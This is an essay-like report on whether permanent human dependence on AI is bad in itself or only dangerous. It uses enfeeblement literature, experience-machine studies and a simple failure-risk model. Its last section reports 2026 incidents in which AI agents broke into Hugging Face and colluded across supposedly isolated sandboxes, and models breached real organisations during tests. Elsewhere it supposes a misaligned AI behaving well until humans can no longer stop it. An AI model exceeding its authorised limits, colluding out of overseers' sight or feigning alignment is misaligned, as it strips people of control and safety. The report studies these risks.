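# Is Permanent Dependence on AI Bad in Itself, or Only Because It Makes Humanity Fragile?

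## What permanent dependence on AI means

Permanent dependence on AI is a possible future condition in which people can no longer keep their civilisation running without AI systems. AI safety researchers and philosophers mostly call it "enfeeblement", and they object to it on two grounds. The first is that it is dangerous, because people who cannot run their own civilisation cannot rescue it if the AI systems fail or stop serving them. The second is that such a life would lack something people ought to have, however well the AI systems performed.

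The tended society is an imagined society of several billion people in which AI systems grow the food, treat the sick, run the power stations, draft and apply the laws, and do the scientific research. They have done all this well for three centuries. Nobody goes hungry, the courts are fair, and new medicines arrive every year. But no living person could take over any of these jobs. The last farmers and surgeons who worked without AI died long ago without training successors, and only AI systems can operate the farms and hospitals now in use. If the AI systems stopped, the stored food would last some weeks. This description leaves open how the society's members spend their days, whether they have a say in what the AI systems aim at, and whether the systems will go on serving them. These can vary while the dependence stays the same, and much of the argument relies on varying them.

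### Dependence, enfeeblement and disempowerment

Dependence here means relying on AI for vital functions without a workable way to perform them otherwise. Ordinary reliance on tools and experts is weaker, because society still has people who know how to do what an individual cannot. A patient cannot take out her own appendix, but thousands of surgeons can, and medical schools train more every year. A modern city would fare very badly without electricity, but engineers understand the grid and can repair it. In the tended society, no human knows how to perform the vital functions that AI handles.

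Know-how of this sort lasts only if each generation passes it on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping advanced AI under human control, estimated on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings. The tended society may still have every manual, but it has no teacher who has ever done the work.

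Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, knowledge and initiative that results from handing tasks to machines. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe it as the sum of many small decisions to delegate, each sensible on its own, and compare it to the way satellite navigation has weakened people's spatial reasoning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the word more broadly, for any physical or mental weakening caused by AI. As a safeguard, it proposes regularly measuring abilities such as attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory so that people would notice a decline.

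Enfeeblement tends to produce dependence, but either can occur alone. People who have forgotten how to read a map are slightly enfeebled, but they are not dependent as long as road signs and passers-by can get them home. Members of the tended society might study physics and medicine eagerly, know more than anyone now alive, and still depend on AI because the farms humans know how to run could not feed several billion people.

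Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over how society is run. The tended society might hold elections, argue about what the AI systems should aim at, and have them carry out what it decided. Its members would then be dependent and probably enfeebled, but not disempowered. Conversely, a conqueror can disempower people without taking away any of their skills. The definitions don't settle whether those elections would mean much for long if voters couldn't check what the AI systems told them. That is an empirical question, and the main one in the literature on gradual disempowerment.

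### When dependence is permanent

Dependence does not become permanent just by lasting a long time, even three centuries. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI could lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) hold that dependence by itself is "insufficient" for permanent disempowerment. People who delegate to AI can still have effective decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement, and while they do, the delegation is reversible in practice. On the route the Sienickis sketch, AI systems take over consequential authority, human agency erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. The loss becomes permanent only at that last step, and each step needs its own evidence. A constitution that still names humans as the rulers is little evidence that they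 remain in control, because formal authority can outlast real influence.

The Sienickis also express the distinction in notation. *H*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the probability that people keep meaningful influence or get it back, given some hazardous process *F*. If *E* is the event of losing that influence for good, then *Q* = P(not *E* | *F*), and the chance of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. A country under an occupation that its allies will probably end has a low *H* and a high *Q*. The Sienickis offer no measured values and say that the scale for *H* is uncalibrated, so the notation only distinguishes current influence from the chance of keeping or regaining it. For dependence on AI, the corresponding questions are how well people could manage without it today and how likely it is that they could ever learn to again.

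That likelihood is harder to judge than it looks if the AI systems are good at their work, because they might also be able to teach it. An AI system that has mastered surgery might be a better tutor than any human surgeon, and it could keep the hospitals open for the generation or two that retraining took. So there has to be some reason why the dependence lasts. The AI systems might refuse to teach. The work might exceed what human beings can learn, or feed more people than any human method could. Or people might not care to learn. In that last case the dependence is not permanent, however long it goes on, because this report defines permanent dependence as dependence that people no longer have any realistic means to end, and these people could still relearn the work. Grey and Segerie explain how people could lose those means. People who hand over enough of their judgment may lose the ability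 to recognise bad advice, and a society may dismantle so much of what it would need to function alone that reversal becomes "practically impossible", even once the risks are plain. This section assumes that the obstacle for the tended society is the work itself, so that nobody could learn the AI systems' methods even from a willing teacher, and no older method would feed the population.

### Alignment and existential catastrophe

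How dangerous the dependence is depends largely on alignment. An AI system is aligned if it acts in line with human interests or values, and reliably aligned if it continues to do so. (What counts as "in line with" is unclear, since what people ask for, what they value and what is good for them can differ.) A system can be misaligned without anyone having bad intentions. Grey and Segerie use the term "misalignment" for AI systems that pursue goals other than those people intended, including systems that appear aligned in training and behave differently afterwards. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his book, Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He thinks such machines would also protect people from enfeeblement. In the long run people do not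 want to lose their abilities, he told the interviewer, so a properly designed machine would sometimes decline to help, as parents at some point stop tying a child's shoelaces. This argument applies only where people prefer to keep their abilities. If the founders of the tended society did, aligned AI would never have let it come about, but they may have preferred not to.

An existential catastrophe is the lasting destruction of humanity's potential. As Sienicki and Sienicki recount, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002 included both the annihilation of intelligent life originating on Earth and the permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential, and Toby Ord in 2020 likewise treated extinction as one of several such threats. Bostrom later described what is destroyed as the potential for "future desirable development", a phrase Bales quotes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Whether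 permanent dependence counts therefore depends on what is desirable. If a society tended by AI goes on curing diseases and settles other planets, someone who cares only that the diseases disappear will say it has kept its potential, while someone who cares that people do the curing, or at least choose the direction, may say it has lost it. The Sienickis grant that classing disempowerment as existential involves normative judgments about which forms of influence matter. So if the AI systems never fail, calling permanent dependence an existential catastrophe cannot show that it is bad in itself, because one has to settle that question before applying the label.

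### Power to do things and power over others

"Disempowerment" is hard to define partly because "power" is. Bales, a philosopher, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get someone else to do what they would not otherwise do. He is most interested in the power to construct a flourishing life. Power-over need not harm the person under it. A basketball coach who decides on training and positions, with the team's consent and for the players' good, disempowers nobody (an example Bales takes from Allen). Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, which always has a victim. But one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients who recover can also do more than they could before. So even if AI systems have become very powerful, it does not follow that people have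 become powerless. One would also have to show that the AI systems gained their power, or use it, at people's expense.

The AI systems of the tended society have enormous power-to. Its members may have plenty as well, since a healthy person with a safe home and a free afternoon can do many things that a medieval ploughman could not. But they lack the power to do certain things without help. Bales calls losing the capacity to build a desirable life incapacitation. He calls humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation disenfranchisement, which corresponds to disempowerment as defined above. The tended society need not suffer from either. It may not escape domination, however, because whoever controls the food supply could coerce everyone else, even if they never try. Bales mostly sets aside unexercised power of this kind, and he leaves open how bad each form of disempowerment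 would be. He also assumes AI systems with no concern for human flourishing, so the tended society is a harder case, because its AI systems may have a great deal of concern for it.

### How well-known warnings join danger and loss

In *Human Compatible*, Russell warns that people will gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a line that Rousse (2026) quotes in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. The loss of knowledge should alarm only someone who thinks the machines might one day fail. The image of the passengers suggests both that dependence makes people fragile and that it is bad in itself, because passengers cannot bring the ship home without the crew and have nothing to do all day but amuse themselves. Russell's remedy, a culture of "autonomy, agency, and ability",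 also addresses both concerns. Ability protects people if the machines fail, whereas many people value autonomy and agency for their own sake.

Russell is more explicit in the interview. He describes E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters have their every need looked after and very little purposeful activity left. He says of such a life, "to me, this is a disaster", and lists it with nuclear war and climate change. The machine in Forster's story does eventually break down, but Russell's complaint is about how people live while it still works. He is therefore calling the loss of purpose, autonomy and learning a disaster in itself. His remark that things would "completely fall apart" without all those person-years of learning explains why people have bothered to learn up to now, although out of context it sounds like a warning of danger. He fears that learning will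 decay once AI removes the need for it. The interviewer's summary adds that people who never had to become competent may be unable to work out what they want AI to do, a danger that would remain even if AI were obedient. Rousse recasts the warning almost wholly as a loss. He argues that people stand to lose the capacity to care about things, which even a flawless crew would do nothing to protect.

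Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has made the case against such dependence twice with co-authors. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list enfeeblement among the hazards that contribute to existential risk. They describe know-how eroding until humanity "loses the ability to self-govern and becomes completely dependent on machines", and compare the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which robots wait on idle humans aboard a starship. When they call enfeeblement a hazard and point to eroding know-how, they are describing a danger. But in an appendix they also write that with enfeeblement "autonomy is undermined", refer to "this and other goods", and elsewhere include autonomy among purported intrinsic goods. Here they are describing a loss that is bad in itself. Losing the ability to self-govern could be either kind of harm, depending on whether one values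 self-government as a safeguard or for its own sake.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) tells the story at more length. There is no coup. Society's problems become faster and more complex, the only feasible response is to rely on AI even more, and people have few incentives left to learn anything. Eventually, "humanity is not flourishing and is no longer in effective control". "Not flourishing" describes the loss, and "no longer in effective control" most naturally describes the danger. Hendrycks and his colleagues give no separate argument for "not flourishing" at that point and seem to expect the reader to see it from the description, though members of the tended society might well disagree that they are not flourishing.

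*ARCHES* switches from loss to danger within two sentences. It first describes enfeeblement as a "serious risk to the value of human society as it currently exists", which reads like a loss in itself. It then uses the words "in particular" to introduce the concern that people with impaired judgment will mismanage hazardous technologies they have inherited. This is a separate concern, since good enough AI management would resolve it without resolving the first. Grey and Segerie handle this better. Their passage on enfeeblement is almost entirely about danger, and they use a separate term, "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for a life's purpose, for the loss of meaning among safe and comfortable people.

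The difference matters in practice because spare systems, outside checks and better alignment would reduce the danger without giving the members of the tended society anything more to do. If the AI systems there had been reliably aligned from the start and would never fail, would anything still be wrong with a society that can no longer do without them?

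## Ways in which dependence could be bad, and how to test for them

Someone who says permanent dependence on AI is bad in itself could mean several things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, philosophers describe intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself", "for its own sake", "as such" or "in its own right". These phrases have different meanings when applied to dependence, and an argument that dependence is bad in one of these senses may not show that it is bad in another.

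### Kinds of value

Instrumental value is the easiest kind to recognise. People put up with the dentist's drill because they want teeth that don't ache. Dependence on AI would be instrumentally bad if it led to famine when the systems failed, or if it gave a few companies power over everyone else.

A thing's intrinsic value, in the strict sense that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, depends only on its internal properties. The pleasure of a warm bath, for example, seems good whatever caused it and whatever comes after. Moore's test is to imagine the thing existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would still be good. A moment of pleasure seems to pass, but a banknote fails because, alone in the universe, it would be just a piece of coloured paper.

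The isolation test cannot be applied to dependence alone. Dependence is a relation between people, machines and the work that keeps the people alive, so nothing is left to judge if everything else is taken away. One could instead imagine that the whole society that machines tend was all that existed, but the verdict would then also cover the fact that its people are well fed and its courts are fair.

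Dependence need not be only instrumentally bad, even if its badness comes from something outside it. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) explains why by separating two questions that philosophers had confused. The first is whether we value a thing as an end (a final good) or for the sake of something else (an instrumental good). The second is whether the thing has its value in itself (an intrinsic good) or gets it from elsewhere (an extrinsic good). Anyone who confuses these questions will treat every extrinsic good as a mere means. For instance, if a thing is good only because people find it pleasant, they will have to call it a means to pleasure, even if people want the thing itself.

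*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post on Korsgaard's paper, uses mementos as an example of things with final value that is not intrinsic. Suppose a woman values a ring because it was her grandmother's, which is a fact about its history and not about its stone. She would refuse to swap it for a perfect copy, even one that brought back the same memories, so she does not value it only as a trigger for remembering. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen make the general claim in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), writing that "There are final values that are not intrinsic", and credit arguments for it to Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill. A sceptic can reply that what the woman really values is the fact that the ring was her grandmother's, and that this fact may have its value intrinsically. On either view, a relation can make something good for its own sake,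 and presumably bad for its own sake too.

Kagan describes a businessman who lives happily because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact they are all deceiving him for their own gain. He never finds out, and the deception has no effects he could notice. Most people still think his life is worse than that of a man who feels the same and really is loved. If they are right, dependence on AI might also be bad because of how it relates people to the machines, even if it never caused any trouble.

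Constitutive value is the value that a part contributes to a whole. Trust, for example, is part of a good friendship, so a friendship is worse as soon as the friends stop trusting each other, even if nothing bad follows. Dependence would likewise be constitutively bad if it were, or included, the absence of something good in itself.

### Two claims behind one phrase

People who call permanent dependence "bad in itself" may mean that depending on AI is bad as such, or that it is bad because it includes a loss of agency or freedom, which are good in themselves. Both claims are about non-instrumental badness and could be true even if the AI never failed. But they need different arguments and have different implications for particular cases.

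In the version of the tended society where people study medicine eagerly, hold real elections and direct what the AI systems do, they still could not feed everyone without AI. If dependence is bad in itself, something is still wrong with their condition, but if it is bad only because it takes away agency, most of what was wrong is gone.

The unqualified claim that dependence is bad in itself is hard to defend. Humanity has always depended on photosynthesis, and there is no prospect of learning to feed the world without it. Hardly anyone thinks this is a misfortune, apart from the danger of crop failure. Similarly, if a man who depends on a pacemaker for every heartbeat is unhappy about it, it is because of his illness or because he worries the battery will fail.

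Anyone who thinks that depending on AI is different from depending on plants has to name the difference. They might say that plants never took over work people used to do for themselves, whereas AI systems would. Their complaint is then about lost agency. Or they might say that a plant cannot decide to withhold its sugar, whereas an AI system could refuse to run the farms. Their complaint is then about domination. I suspect that most people who object to dependence "as such" would give one of these explanations if pressed. If so, they object to something that dependence on AI includes or brings with it, rather than to dependence itself.

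Including a loss is also different from bringing one about. If people who no longer need to learn medicine become bored and passive, dependence has caused a loss and is instrumentally bad to that extent. A remedy might prevent the boredom without ending the dependence. But dependence on AI includes one loss by definition, because people who depend on AI cannot perform the vital functions without it. No remedy can restore that ability without reducing the dependence. It is still an open question whether this inability is a loss of anything good in itself or whether, like our inability to digest grass, it is not.

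The absence of something good does not always make a condition bad. A town without an opera house may still be a good town, even if an opera house would make it better. Anyone who calls permanent dependence constitutively bad, rather than merely less good than independence, has to argue that people are owed what they lack, or that no life could go well without it.

### Comparing two societies

Nobody can isolate dependence, so we can instead compare two societies that differ only in whether they depend on AI. The same AI systems do the same work equally well in both the tended society and the capable society. But in the capable society, enough people could take over the farms and hospitals if they had to, though they never have to. If the capable society still seems better, the reason cannot be better food or longer lives.

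But the two societies still differ in how people spend their days and what they know, because anyone able to take over a hospital must have trained for years. Someone who prefers the capable society may prefer it because its people are more skilled. To remove this difference, suppose that people in both societies train to the same standard on simulators. The capable society also has idle hospitals that people can run by hand, and enough spare land to feed everyone by older methods. The tended society has neither, so its people could not keep everyone alive without AI, even though they are just as skilled.

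The only remaining difference between the two societies is some unused land and equipment. These would be extremely valuable if the AI might fail, or if people might later want to live without it, but the comparison rules out both possibilities. So I find it hard to see why the tended society's members should mind lacking the land and equipment. Someone who thinks it bad to be at another's mercy, however kind the other is, will disagree. Almost everyone else will find that they preferred the capable society for its skills and safety.

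Moore himself would have objected that comparing a single pair of societies could mislead. He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, much as salt improves soup but ruins tea. Dependence might likewise make no difference to a society of busy amateur surgeons but a large difference to a society of idlers. One would have to compare several pairs, each with a different way of life, and see where the verdict changes.

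A preference for the capable society also proves very little if people can choose it without giving anything up. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises this problem for comparisons of individual lives. Suppose two lives are equally happy and one also contains something that might be valuable. Anyone who gives even a one per cent chance to its being valuable should choose the life that has it, so their choice doesn't reveal whether they think it valuable, let alone how valuable. The same goes for independence. A more informative comparison would involve a sacrifice. Suppose the capable society keeps its surgeons in practice by letting them do a tenth of all operations, and a few hundred patients a year die who would have lived under AI care. A person who still prefers the capable society, and really believes the AI will never fail, must think that independence or something it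 includes is worth those deaths. I doubt many people would keep the preference in that case, though they might if fewer patients died.

### The experience machine

These comparisons rely on intuitions about societies that nobody has seen, and these intuitions may be unreliable. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this problem most thoroughly for another imaginary case, Robert Nozick's experience machine.

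Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The user floats in a tank while the machine stimulates the brain to produce any experiences the user likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a later version in which the choice is for life and users forget making it. "Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply the machines to everyone, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

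Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he took the refusal to count against mental state theories of well-being, such as hedonism. On these theories, only how a person's life feels from the inside affects how well it goes. The argument is best understood as an inference to the best explanation. If people would give up a great deal of pleasure to stay in contact with reality, the most likely explanation is that this contact is good for them in itself.

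The argument matters here because a mental state theory would rule out most of the complaints against reliable dependence. If only feelings count, a dependence that people enjoy or never think about can be bad for them only through its effects on their feelings. Refuting the theory would remove this objection to the complaints, but it would not show that they are correct. Someone could refuse Nozick's machine and still see nothing wrong with the tended society, where, unlike in the machine, people have real friends and the AI systems cure real diseases.

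The experience machine is also a useful case because its users depend almost completely on suppliers who will never fail them. If people can't judge the machine without worrying about breakdowns, they probably can't judge the tended society that way either.

### What people choose, and why

Most people do refuse the machine when they read Nozick's story. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put it to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them, or 84 per cent, chose reality. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter and 13 per cent said they would, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. (In PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers later wondered whether they should have asked what it would be rational to do.)

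The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse Nozick's offer of an experience machine because they are attached to the life they have. In a 2010 experiment, he asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could now unplug. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, they should be keen to leave. Each version of the story had 24 participants. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, only three chose it. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half still preferred the machine. In a version that said only that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay. Basil Smith later tried a similar version on a more varied group from two countries and found that 71 per cent would stay.

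De Brigard blamed status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion. The evidence is weaker than summaries sometimes suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 per cent chose reality when De Brigard reversed the story, but that figure comes from the prison version, and status quo bias isn't needed to explain why people would avoid prison. As Weijers observes, De Brigard also never gave Nozick's original story to his own students, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording and how much from the people. The reversed story also makes the machine the status quo, so any status quo bias would favour the machine.

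Weijers tried to avoid status quo bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now settle in one of them. Among some 80 students, 54.5 per cent thought Boris should choose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than would enter Nozick's machine. Weijers (2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*) attributes about 16 points of the rise to removing distracting features of the story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and the last 12 to making Boris's past half machine and half reality. That last step is aimed most directly at status quo bias, and it accounts for less than a third of the change, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias.

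But most of Boris's best times had been in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) argues that Weijers's students might have cared about reality but cared more about pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this too, because people were more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland rewrote Boris's story so that both lives would be equally long and happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three thought Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had evidently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

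Rowland offered no option for calling the two lives equally good, which the encyclopedia's author considers a serious flaw. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. It is harder to answer the objection that respondents gave up nothing by choosing reality. A respondent who thought reality probably worthless, but wasn't certain, would still have chosen it for Boris.

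People seem more willing to accept an experience machine when their friends and family have already entered one. In the 2018 study, Weijers asked 140 American adults about a machine for one person, and 42 per cent thought they should accept it. He told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent accepted. Much of what looks like attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people, whom the tended society would not take away. According to the encyclopedia's summary of *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), 29 per cent of participants accepted a machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that made life feel better. The pill does not alter a person's perception of the world, so participants may have had a good reason to treat the two differently, rather than just disliking the idea of being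 in a tank.

Across these studies, the share of people choosing reality ranges from 13 per cent, when their real life is in a prison cell, to 90 per cent, when they give up nothing by choosing it. Bias cannot explain all of this variation, because people also respond, as they should, to what is at stake in each story. But the range is wide enough that nobody, including philosophers, should treat an answer to one version as direct evidence of what is valuable. Guido Löhr gave several versions to philosophers and laypeople and found the philosophers' answers only slightly more consistent.

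Kimberly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that supplies constant, heroin-like bliss without any virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent said this was a good future that we should want to bring about. The result suggests that people want more from the future than pleasure, but the machine removes all activity as well as independence, so we can't tell from the answers which loss participants objected to.

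### Whether people believe the machine works

The most important result for the tended society is that some readers don't accept the stipulation that nothing will go wrong. Weijers asked his students to justify their choices, and 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as that the machine might break down or fail to deliver the promised bliss. Löhr counted readers as mistaken if they rejected parts of the story or added to it. By this measure, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misread the case, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople.

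A third is a large share, but if one drops the resisters from Weijers's sample, roughly 44 of the remaining 57 students still refused the machine. This correction is rough, because some of those who accepted the machine may have misread the story too. Weijers also cautions that people may not know the real causes of their judgments, so a student who wrote about wanting real friends could still have been uneasy about a power cut.

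Three centuries of faultless AI government must be at least as hard to believe in as a reliable tank. Whatever the description says, some readers who condemn the tended society will be imagining one whose AI might fail. When they call it bad "in itself", they may be judging it to be dangerous. The only way to find out is to ask them what they expect to happen there, and whether they would change their verdict if they were sure it wouldn't happen.

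### The reversal test

Status quo bias could affect views about dependence more directly, because nearly everyone who judges the tended society grew up outside it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with a poor one. Researchers offered both groups the same combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheap, unreliable service. Of those who already had the unreliable service, 58 per cent preferred it and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable supply. If people's preferences about electricity depend this much on what they already have, their judgments of a civilisation run by AI may be unreliable too.

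The reversal test is Bostrom and Ord's method for detecting status quo bias. If people think that either raising or lowering some quantity would have bad consequences overall, they should explain why the present level is the best available. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they prefer it because it is the present level. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. People who oppose making everyone cleverer rarely want to make everyone stupider, yet it would be a strange coincidence if today's average were ideal.

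To apply the reversal test to dependence, we can ask someone who opposes relying more on machines whether people should rely on them less than they do now, without chemical fertiliser or the electricity grid. Most would say no, since billions might starve. That is an adequate explanation rather than a sign of bias, because Bostrom and Ord allow people to answer the test by pointing to the harm a transition would cause, which includes famine. A critic can consistently hold that today's dependence is already regrettable and that ending it would be far worse.

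The test also concerns consequences overall, whereas the claim that dependence is bad in itself concerns only one way a society may be worse. To examine that claim, one should ask whether people would welcome less dependence if it meant no loss of food or health. Nearly everyone would, so critics of AI dependence pass the test easily. But they would welcome it even if they cared only about safety. Passing therefore shows that their opposition is not mere attachment to the present, but it does not show whether they object to the danger or to the dependence itself.

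Bostrom and Ord have a second version of their test, for people who oppose a change because of the harm done in making it. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy can cancel the effect. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless someone puts it back. Nobody would put it back, so Bostrom and Ord argue that it would probably have been good to take the therapy even without the poison. A parallel argument for dependence fails, because if some natural change made people less dependent on machines without making them poorer, nobody would intervene to restore the old level. People value the harvests that dependence makes possible, and would happily have them without it.

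Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is also weaker for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Permanent dependence on AI for everything is close to the largest possible change in dependence. Unlike the smaller steps before it, it also removes the means of going back.

### Is the unease a leftover fear?

A debunking argument is meant to show that people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, so that their holding it is no evidence for it. A fairly natural one applies to reliable dependence. For most of history, people who could not live without a more powerful party tended to suffer for it. Landlords raised rents and masters sold children. It was safer to be wary of anyone who controlled the food supply, even those who had behaved well so far. People who inherited this wariness, or learned it from stories, would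 feel uneasy about the tended society even after being told that its AI systems would never mistreat anyone. They would feel the same unease if reliable dependence were harmless, so the unease is not evidence that reliable dependence is bad in itself.

The experience machine surveys give this some support, because people keep worrying about failures that the story has ruled out. Sharon Hewitt, a philosopher who wrote about Nozick's case, adds that people often cannot tell where their immediate reactions come from, and that thinking harder may not reveal it. Matthew Silverstein also tried to debunk refusals of the machine, arguing that a hidden concern for pleasure produces even the apparent preference for reality. His explanation requires that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, which the refusals themselves seem to contradict. The argument about unreliable masters requires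 only that a habit of caution outlasts its usefulness, as when people fear harmless snakes.

The debunker can agree that reliable dependence might be bad in itself and claim only that our unease gives us no reason to think so. The usual reply is that the origin of a belief does not show it to be false. A child may believe that the stove is hot only because her brother said so to frighten her, and the stove may still be hot. This is correct, but it rebuts only the stronger claim that dependence is not bad in itself, which the debunker does not need to make.

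A better reply is that the history supports more than one explanation. Bad masters both hurt their dependants and ruled them, so the people who resented it may have learned to hate the beatings, the ruling, or both. Freed slaves who had been well fed did not generally ask to go back. If part of the inherited unease is a response to living under another's power, it may be an accurate response to something that good treatment does not remove. We cannot tell from history how much of the unease comes from cruelty and how much from being ruled, because there are no examples of masters who were reliably kind for centuries.

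The debunker's argument also applies to the opposite intuition, that nothing is wrong with the tended society. People's ancestors were hungry and ill for thousands of years, which would dispose anyone to think a society is fine if it provides enough food and good medical care. A debunker who dismisses the unease because of a history of cruel masters must therefore dismiss this contentment too, and then neither side can rely on its intuitions about the society.

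Both sides would have to give reasons. If someone can say what the members of the tended society lack, and why it would matter even if no one there missed it, she is no longer relying on a bare feeling, and explaining where the feeling came from doesn't refute her argument. The debunking argument also doesn't discredit wariness as a guide to danger, because it depends on the assumption that the AI systems are reliable. If they aren't, people would need their old fear of unreliable masters.

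## Fragility and the loss of the ability to correct AI

If AI systems might let people down, there is an ordinary reason to avoid depending on them, and it requires no view about what makes a life go well. The instrumental argument against permanent dependence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI systems that perform vital functions may fail, or may turn out to be misaligned.
2. People who depend on these systems are less likely to notice in time.
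3. When they do notice, they are less able to repair the systems or to manage without them.
4. A serious failure would therefore cost them more, and the loss would last longer, than if they could still do the work themselves.

The first premise is about AI, and it should worry anyone who uses AI for something important. The second and third are about people's dependence on AI. A society that can spot a failing AI system and take over its work may suffer badly for a while, but it recovers.

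### A model of the risk

A simple model shows how the premises combine. Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure in any one year, *d* the chance that people notice it in time, and *c* the chance that they correct it once they have noticed. People escape a given failure with probability *dc*, so the yearly chance of a lasting loss is *p*(1 − *dc*). To avoid a loss for *T* years, they have to avoid one in every single year, which gives

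P(loss by year *T*) = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *dc*))^*T*

If a serious failure happens once in a thousand years on average (*p* = 0.001) and the period is a thousand years (*T* = 1,000), the chance of a lasting loss is about 63 per cent when people can never notice and correct a failure (*dc* = 0). It is about 9.5 per cent when they catch and correct nine failures in ten (*dc* = 0.9). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*, *d* or *c* for a civilisation run by AI.

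Because *d* and *c* multiply, being mediocre at both gives little protection. People who notice half of all serious failures and can correct half of those they notice still face a 53 per cent chance of loss over the thousand years. To reach *dc* = 0.9, they would need about 95 per cent on each. Much of the danger also comes from the dependence being permanent. Even with no ability to correct anything, fifty years of dependence carries a risk of only about 5 per cent.

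The tended society's members can't infer from three centuries without a serious failure that their AI systems will never fail. If the probability of a serious failure is *p* = 0.001 a year, a society still has a 74 per cent chance of getting through three centuries without one.

If *p* is zero, the chance of loss is zero for every value of *d*, *c* and *T*, so the instrumental argument gives no reason to object to dependence. Someone who accepts that the AI will never fail and still objects must have some other reason. The argument also loses nearly all its force if *p* is tiny. If *p* is one in a million per year, even people who can correct nothing face about a 0.1 per cent chance of loss over a thousand years.

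The model's least realistic assumption is probably that *p* stays constant. If better engineering halved it every century, starting from 0.001, the total risk would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long the dependence lasted. Uncertainty about *p* also changes the result. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to have a *p* of 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of loss over a thousand years is 43 per cent instead of 63, because half of the possible futures contain no failures. Misalignment could make the risk higher than the model suggests, because the model treats *p* and *dc* as unrelated. A misaligned AI might behave well until people had lost the ability to stop it, in which case *p* would rise as *dc* fell.

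### What the incidents of 2026 suggest

Reports from AI developers in 2026 show that current systems sometimes act outside the limits their developers set. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Later that month another developer, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September OpenAI shelved the release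 of a newer model that did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

None of these was a serious failure in the model's sense, since none threatened a society's food or power. The two sets of break-ins also happened during hacking tests, so they are poor evidence about how an AI system would run a farm. They do count against setting *p* at zero for systems like today's, but they give no basis for any particular number.

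They also show that correcting an AI system is much easier while little depends on it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), without interrupting anyone's food supply. People do not always manage even a pause. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to interrupt AI systems, examines five documented harms and finds that in four of them nothing stopped the system.

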